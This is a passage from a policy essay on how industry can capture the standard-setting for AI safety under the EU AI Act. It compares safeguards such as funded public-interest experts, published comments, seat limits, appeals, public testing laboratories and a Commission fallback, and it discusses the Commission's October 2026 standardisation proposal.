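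Safety standards should not remain voluntary, because they protect people only if companies follow them. Enforcement also produces evidence about whether a standard works. For example, the FCC could see that its caller identification rules were too vague because companies had recorded the grades on millions of calls.

Governments should strengthen enforcement and the safeguards against capture at the same time. Illinois has until 2028 to decide what its auditors will check. If they rely on methods from the Frontier Model Forum, people outside the industry should be able to examine and challenge those methods before the audits begin. Equally, a consumer group with two policy staff should not have to spend years balancing industry's influence on a committee whose standard no one will enforce.

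## Which safeguards would work

Most of the proposed safeguards against capture block only one way for companies to influence standards. A company that loses its majority on a committee still has its private test data, and a company that must publish its comments can still move the work to another body.

### Paying public-interest experts

Funding experts would be a cheap way to fill empty seats. At the 120,000 euros per expert assumed earlier, two full-time AI experts for each of the four Annex III organizations would cost 960,000 euros a year, or about 23% of what the EU now gives these organizations for standards work across all fields.

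California's Public Utilities Commission has funded similar work since the 1980s by making utilities reimburse consumer groups that make a "substantial contribution" to a decision and could not otherwise afford to take part. The utilities pass the cost on to their customers. This has let some groups keep their own specialists for decades. But the money comes after the decision, and the state auditor found in 2013 that the commission was slow to process claims, which is hard on a small charity. A standards body that copied the scheme would also need an outsider to judge contributions, because if the committee judged them, experts would earn more by agreeing with the majority.

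Funding helps organizations attend standards meetings more reliably than it gives them influence. ANEC, the consumer organization, changed one line of a standard in six years. The European Commission concedes that although the Annex III organizations' funding has grown, they still struggle with long procedures, the way standards bodies are run and a shortage of skills.

Companies can get round this safeguard by hiring the best public-interest experts or by having their own associations reclassified. *Enhancing employer participation in European standardisation* (2026), from the German employers' confederation BDA, asks the EU to treat employers as "representatives of the public interest" and points out that the current law names only the workers' side. The complaint is fair on labour matters, but if the EU agreed, money or seats meant to counterbalance companies could go to the companies'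 own lobby.

### Publishing affiliations, clients and comments

Outsiders could detect capture much more easily if they knew who pays each expert and who asked for each change. Companies have kept coming to 3GPP and IETF meetings even though the records are public.

Engineers may speak less freely on the record, however. There is some evidence on this from the US central bank. In 1993, members of its interest-rate committee learned that the bank had kept transcripts of their meetings, and it agreed to publish them five years after each meeting. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compared the discussions before and after this change and found that less experienced members came better prepared but also conformed more. The better preparation seemed to matter more overall.

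A committee could limit the damage by publishing its records when the public enquiry opens. Experts could still explore ideas in private, and outsiders would have time to object. This would be technically easy, since ETSI already gives portal accounts to the Commission, CEN and CENELEC so they can read working documents without requesting each one.

Disclosure helps only if somebody acts on it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose that incentive, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

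Companies can also agree on a position in a private call, which will not appear in the minutes, and let one of them present it. A table listing every comment, its author's employer and the reason for accepting or rejecting it would still show whose proposals succeed. The European Ombudsman's suggestions to the Commission could help bring about such a table.

### Limiting votes, seats and chairs

American standards bodies have long limited the influence of each interest group, with mixed results. The National Fire Protection Association now lets no interest hold more than a third of the votes on a technical committee. But the steel companies in the conduit case lost in the expert panel and then won at the annual meeting, where anyone who joined could vote. The association has since restricted voting at that meeting to people who have been members for 180 days. This rule protects against packing,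 adds almost no burden, and would have kept the late arrivals in Sweden from voting on Microsoft's format.

A balance of interests on a committee does not guarantee a strict standard. The American standard for window blinds, which the manufacturers' association developed under ANSI's rules, still allowed dangerously long cords on custom-made blinds for years.

Officers can also do harm without a vote. In 1971, a company wrote to ASME, an American engineering association, to ask whether its boiler code allowed a delay in a device that shuts off the fuel when water runs low. The company dominated the market for these devices, and one of its executives was vice-chair of the responsible subcommittee. He and the chair had helped draft the question. The chair then drafted the reply, which implied that a smaller rival's product was unsafe, and the company's salespeople showed it to customers. In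 *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the association liable. Requiring officers to step aside when a decision affects their employer would have been more useful here than limiting votes.

The simplest safeguard for European committees would be a cap on how many members come from one employer. The IETF has such a cap for the committee that picks its leaders, where no more than two of the ten voting members may share an employer. In JTC 21, a cap would prevent several countries from appointing people who all report to the same manager. The EU has so far regulated nationality instead. EUbusiness describes an amendment proposed in 2022 that reserved key decisions on standards requested by the Commission for national bodies. Under that amendment, companies could still work through the national committees.

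Limiting company seats reduces a committee's expertise, especially on frontier AI. If a committee can find only ten qualified people outside the companies, a one-third limit allows at most five company experts. Companies can also get around the limits by relabeling their people as consultants or funding academics, so the limits depend on members honestly disclosing who pays them.

### A vote or an appeal

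The Annex III organizations have no vote in JTC 21. Adding their four votes to those of the 34 national bodies would rarely change the outcome, and giving each a veto would let one organization block a standard that most of the public wants. A right to appeal to somebody outside the standards body looks more promising. Internal appeals failed in the disputes over plastic conduit, Microsoft's document format and copy protection at the W3C.

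Only a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard after the Commission has cited it. The EU could extend this right to the Annex III organizations. Environmental groups already have a similar right. They can ask the Commission to review its own decisions and go to the EU's courts if it refuses. For years the Commission rejected most requests as inadmissible because the right to a review covered only decisions on individual cases. The EU widened that right in 2021.

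Companies can delay a strict standard by encouraging a friendly group to appeal it. The standard should therefore stay in force during the appeal, and the Commission should have a fixed deadline to answer. An appeal body would also need access to the committee's records, because otherwise it could judge only the finished text.

### Public laboratories

The second hypothetical committee deleted its pathogen test because of the developers' private trials. It needed someone who could repeat those trials, and none of these measures would have helped with that.

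Companies submit face recognition software to NIST, which tests it on government photographs that the companies have never seen, so they cannot train on the test. In 2019, NIST reported on 189 programs from 99 developers. Many of them wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often in some demographic groups than in others. A customer or a standards committee could rely on these figures without trusting any developer.

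Rivals can check each other too. Before choosing a new encryption standard in 2000, NIST held an open competition in which teams from several countries submitted 15 designs and tried to break one another's. The contest took more than three years, but it brought in far more expertise than the agency had. NIST's random number generator, which came from a single expert party, never went through such a contest.

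The AI safety institutes could run a laboratory of this kind for frontier models. Their main difficulty would be access, because a developer can withhold its newest model or argue that results on an older one no longer apply. As a partial solution that needs no funding, a committee should not delete a test because of data that an independent laboratory cannot check. This rule would sometimes keep a bad test in a draft longer than necessary, but the developer could end the delay by sharing its data.

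### Free texts and expiry dates

Making standards free helps people who could never afford them, but by itself does little to change who writes them. The IETF's documents have always been free, yet companies employ most of their authors.

Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, reports that the Commission had received no harmonised standards based on ISO or IEC texts for citation since March 2024, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled for free access. ISO and IEC were protecting their copyright. Companies in other industries therefore went without the presumption of conformity that those standards would have given them. Free access could also make capture slightly easier if standards bodies replace lost sales with higher membership fees, because they would then depend more on their largest members, though public money could prevent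 this.

Expiry dates limit how long a captured standard can do harm. The US electrical code has a new edition every three years, which is partly why the steel companies' victory over plastic conduit did not last.

But each revision reopens every clause, and companies can better afford to take part every time. A consumer group that got a safety test into a standard would have to defend it again every few years. A committee can also renew a text without changing it, or miss the deadline. The EU's pesticide approvals expire, but the Commission has to extend them when a review runs late through no fault of the manufacturer. It did so for the weedkiller glyphosate in 2022.

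Expiry dates work best for test methods, which age quickly, and only if a public authority has a replacement ready. The replacement matters most, because without one, a developer that dislikes a test can get rid of it by stalling the revision until the test expires.

### Common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write such a replacement itself. It can adopt common specifications for high-risk systems or for general-purpose models if it has requested a harmonised standard and at least one of these things has happened:

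- No standards body accepted the request.
- The standards bodies missed the deadline.
- Their standards do not deal adequately with fundamental rights.
- Their standards do not comply with the request.

Common specifications also require that the Official Journal cites no suitable standard and is unlikely to cite one within a reasonable time. The Commission must consult an advisory forum that includes companies, civil society and academics, and the member states vote on the text. Companies that follow the specifications gain the presumption of conformity, while others must show that their own solutions are at least as good. Common specifications therefore put more pressure on companies than harmonised standards do. The Commission must repeal them when it cites a harmonised standard on the same subject.

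Article 41 covers frontier models, but the Commission has not requested a standard for them, so it cannot yet use its power under that article. A request would make a public fallback possible, but it would also leave the first draft to committees in which developers' employees can write the text.

In 2022, the Commission used the same instrument, common specifications, for the riskiest kinds of medical tests, such as those that screen donated blood for HIV. The specifications set results that a product must reach. An HIV screening test, for example, must correctly clear at least 99.5% of ordinary blood donors. A public authority can therefore write a demanding performance standard. But public laboratories had been testing these products for decades, and everyone agreed on what a correct result was. Public laboratories don't have decades of experience with tests for deception, and not everyone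 agrees on what a correct result would be.

The conditions for adopting common specifications for high-risk AI systems were probably met when CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline in August 2025, but the European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning any "at this stage". Its main reasons were that the standards process captures the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society, and that it remained committed to helping JTC 21 finish. It was also considering alternatives that would be ready when the duties began, such as guidance to fill the gaps.

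Those are respectable reasons, and limited staff was probably another. About a dozen officials reviewed the drafts in 2025, and writing standards on ten topics would take many more people than reviewing them. Guidance is quicker to write than standards, but it does not give companies the presumption of conformity, so it puts less pressure on the committee.

### How a fallback changes the bargain

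Suppose company experts and public-interest experts both have to accept a safety test. If they fail to agree and nobody steps in, each developer interprets the law alone and spends 2 million euros per model on lawyers and 1 million on testing. The companies will therefore accept a test that costs up to the total of 3 million. If spending on testing is taken as a crude measure of safety, the public-interest experts will accept any test that costs more than 1 million.

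Now suppose the Commission has drafted a test that costs 8 million, and everyone thinks there is a 90% chance it will adopt this test if the committee fails to agree. Not reaching a deal would then cost a company 7.5 million on average (90% of 8 million plus 10% of 3 million). The public-interest experts could expect 7.3 million worth of testing without a deal, so they would refuse anything weaker.

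| Chance that the Commission acts | Weakest test the public-interest experts accept | Strictest test the companies accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | €1 million | €3 million |
| 10% | €1.7 million | €3.5 million |
| 90% | €7.3 million | €7.5 million |

The Commission does not have to adopt its own common specifications for the threat of them to work. The threat also removes the advantage of stalling for a company that would rather have no test at all. But it changes little if nobody believes it, and the Commission made it less credible by announcing that it had no plans for common specifications.

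The content of the fallback matters just as much. If companies persuaded the Commission to draft a test that cost only 2 million, a 90% chance of that test would lower the most they would accept in the committee to 2.1 million, leaving them better off than with no fallback.

The Commission also has little time. If a specification takes 18 months to write, one started in January 2027 will be finished in July 2028, seven months after the first duties for high-risk systems begin. To make the threat credible, the Commission would need to hire the drafters and publish a first text while the committee is still working. Some of that work would be wasted if the committee delivered a good standard.

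### The two-track proposal

Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, and the consultant Patricia Shaw propose that the Commission take charge of some standards from the start (University of Birmingham, *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*).

CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would keep responsibility for standards that mainly make products work together or provide minimum protection for health and safety. The Commission would preside over common specifications where a product affects many groups in many settings, particularly if their interests conflict with the provider's or the issue is politically contentious. Yeung and Shaw put the AI Act's high-risk standards in the second category because they affect privacy, freedom of information and protection from discrimination. When it became clear that JTC 21 would miss its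 August deadline, they urged the Commission to step in through a more open process.

This is a sensible way to return value judgements to a public authority, but the boundary is hard to apply to frontier AI. A limit on how much a model may help someone make a pathogen is a health and safety rule, which suggests that the standards bodies should set it. But it also affects everyone and sets the public's interest against the developer's, which suggests that the Commission should. The conflict of interest is the better guide because it makes capture likely. Yeung and Shaw say the criteria and procedures need more work.

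BEUC, the European consumer organization, proposes in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that the law bar standards from defining ethical values or fundamental rights. It also wants the European Commission's internal review board to check that new laws do not leave lawmaking to standards bodies. These measures would prevent some problems before a standards committee meets, but legislators would have to settle questions that they often leave vague in order to reach agreement.

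According to EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), the European Disability Forum went further at a hearing in March. It wanted an accountable public body to develop all the standards that the Commission needs, modelled on the US Access Board, which writes accessibility rules for the US government. Thirteen of the board's 25 members come from the public, and most of those 13 must have disabilities.

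The Access Board addresses the complaint about representation, but it has been slow. It took from 2006 to 2017 to revise its rules for computers and software, nearly twice as long as the average harmonised standard takes. For websites, it adopted guidelines that the W3C had already written, which shows that a public authority with the final say can still need a private body's expertise.

Having the Commission write common specifications instead would not end lobbying either. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, but providers of general-purpose models still weakened parts of it through private workshops and threats not to sign. Common specifications need no signatures, so companies could not make that threat, but they could still lobby in private workshops.

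### What industry and trade bodies object to

Kommerskollegium accepts common specifications as a fallback but worries about how the Commission would write them. CEN and CENELEC have committees, enquiries and a consensus rule, but it is unclear who would take part in drafting common specifications. This objection is strong in general but slightly weaker for AI, because the Act requires the Commission to consult the advisory forum. Still, being consulted on a finished draft gives less influence than writing it alongside other experts.

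The Swedish board also fears that the fallback will become routine. By its count, ten EU laws already provided for common specifications, and the Commission had proposed adding them to sixteen more without clearly requiring officials to try harmonised standards first. Common specifications are attractive partly because the Commission counts slow standard-setting among the ten worst barriers in the single market, according to *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* from KAN, a German body for workplace safety in standards. Legislators have since added limits. A European Parliament summary of the changes to product law describes common specifications as a last resort for urgent concerns, and Parliament can send the Commission a detailed objection.

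World trade rules are another concern, because under them governments are supposed to base technical rules on international standards. If Europe departs from ISO and IEC texts, its exporters may have to follow two sets of rules. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, made a similar point at the March hearing. But the trade rules allow an exception where an international standard would not achieve a legitimate aim, and the mismatch between ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act is a good example. Copyright is harder to resolve, because if the Commission builds on an ISO text, it must either pay for free access or risk another lawsuit.

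### The proposal of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a regulation on standardization to replace the one from 2012. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), standards that the Commission requests would have clearer deadlines, and common specifications would be a "targeted fallback measure". Companies could sometimes use interim documents to show conformity while a committee finishes the full standard.

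Under the proposal, European and national standards bodies would have stronger duties to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities can participate effectively, and would face new transparency and accountability requirements. Standards developed under EU law would be free to read in dedicated repositories. The proposal would also let other standards organizations contribute technical work where the need is urgent or highly specialized, and would make more use of specifications from outside the European system. Adach also lists a chief standardisation officer and a centre of excellence among the changes.

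Clear deadlines make a fallback more credible because everyone can see when the committee has failed. But CEN and CENELEC missed clear deadlines in 2025 and the Commission did not step in, so the new law would work only if officials were ready to use it. The duty to ensure participation has a similar weakness. *EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025), by the environmental coalition ECOS, complains that the 2012 law already recognizes civil society's role but has not removed the barriers to its participation. A duty would have more effect if the Commission responded to violations by withholding money or refusing to cite a standard.

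According to Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE* (2026), CEN and CENELEC support faster standards but say parts of the European Commission's proposal could weaken and fragment the system. They defend a partnership that brings companies, authorities, consumers and researchers together through national bodies. Under the proposal, they would also lose some of their exclusive position and sales.

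Groups representing small firms have mixed views of the EU's proposed standardisation regulation. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SBS and two business associations welcome earlier access to the presumption of conformity through technical specifications, and the survival of most of the rules on inclusiveness. But they read the proposal as limiting their representatives to standards that support EU law, and they fear that free access to standards will use up money for their experts. They want common specifications and the new "Designated Standards Development Organisations" used strictly as a last resort. In December, Peixoto's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) announced a joint paper in which the three organizations call for stronger representation.

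Before the proposal appeared, civil society groups had asked for more control by public authorities. ANEC wanted clearer requests and a permanent, multidisciplinary team of reviewers inside the Commission, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. The proposed centre of excellence could become that team if it employs people who can test a standard's substance. At the March hearing, the trade unions objected to the fees that standards bodies charge. Free access to the texts of standards does not settle that complaint, because a union may still have to pay to join the committee.

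### Do more standards organizations widen participation?

Open technology groups are the most enthusiastic about the proposal. OpenForum Europe welcomes it and expects open source communities to benefit significantly (Adach). The IAB, which oversees the IETF's technical direction, had already asked for more recognition of IETF standards. Anyone can join the IETF for free, whereas an independent programmer who wants to work on a CEN standard has to go through a national body. The change would probably let more people take part in setting standards for internet protocols and file formats.

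The digital industry also asked the EU to give global consortia a formal role in standardisation. ECIS's *Revision of EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025) proposed giving OASIS, the W3C, the IETF and Ecma the same status as CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and wanted a "market-driven" place for IT standards. Bitkom's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* (2025) argued that the existing system could include global consortia with few legal changes, and that industry should drive the improvements. Yet Ecma is the industry association that submitted Microsoft's document format to ISO and IEC for fast-track approval.

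Industry is divided on this. Orgalim, which represents manufacturers, wanted to keep the number of European standards organizations the same. DIGITALEUROPE's *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025) blamed slow citation and other implementation problems more than the law itself.

For frontier AI safety, admitting other organizations would mainly make it easier for companies to choose a forum that favors them. Tests for dangerous abilities clearly fit the description "urgent or highly specialised", and the organizations that know most about them are close to the developers. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, could offer a finished test method long before JTC 21 could draft one. Companies could not move the work on their own, because the Commission would decide which organizations to admit, but the officials they would have to persuade are under pressure to save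 time.

The Commission could keep most of the benefit by treating the two kinds of standard differently. It could accept a consortium's file format if there is evidence that products using it work together. It should accept a safety test only from an organization that lets outsiders vote and read the comments, and only after a public laboratory has tried the method. Otherwise, the participation duties on CEN and CENELEC would give companies another reason to go elsewhere.

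If governments can adopt only a few safeguards, they should start with published comments, a public laboratory and a fallback that the authority has already drafted. Grants for experts and limits on seats also help, but a balanced committee without evidence still has to trust the developers. In the table, "partly" means that a safeguard makes a channel harder to use or shortens the harm.

| Safeguard | Outnumbering others | Packing votes or controlling chairs | Stalling | Withholding test data | Moving to another forum |
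| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid public-interest experts | Mostly closes it | No effect | Partly | No effect | No effect |
| Published affiliations and comments | Partly | Partly | Partly | No effect | No effect |
| Limits on votes, seats and chairs | Partly | Mostly closes it | No effect | No effect | May encourage it |
| Appeal to an outside authority | No effect | Partly | May encourage it | Partly | No effect |
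| Public laboratory | No effect | No effect | Partly | Closes it for released models | No effect |
| Free texts | Slightly | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Expiry dates | No effect | Partly | May encourage it | No effect | No effect |
| Credible public fallback | No effect | Partly | Mostly closes it | No effect | Partly |
| All eight together | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Closed while companies believe in the fallback | Open for unreleased models | Open if regulators accept a weaker body's text |
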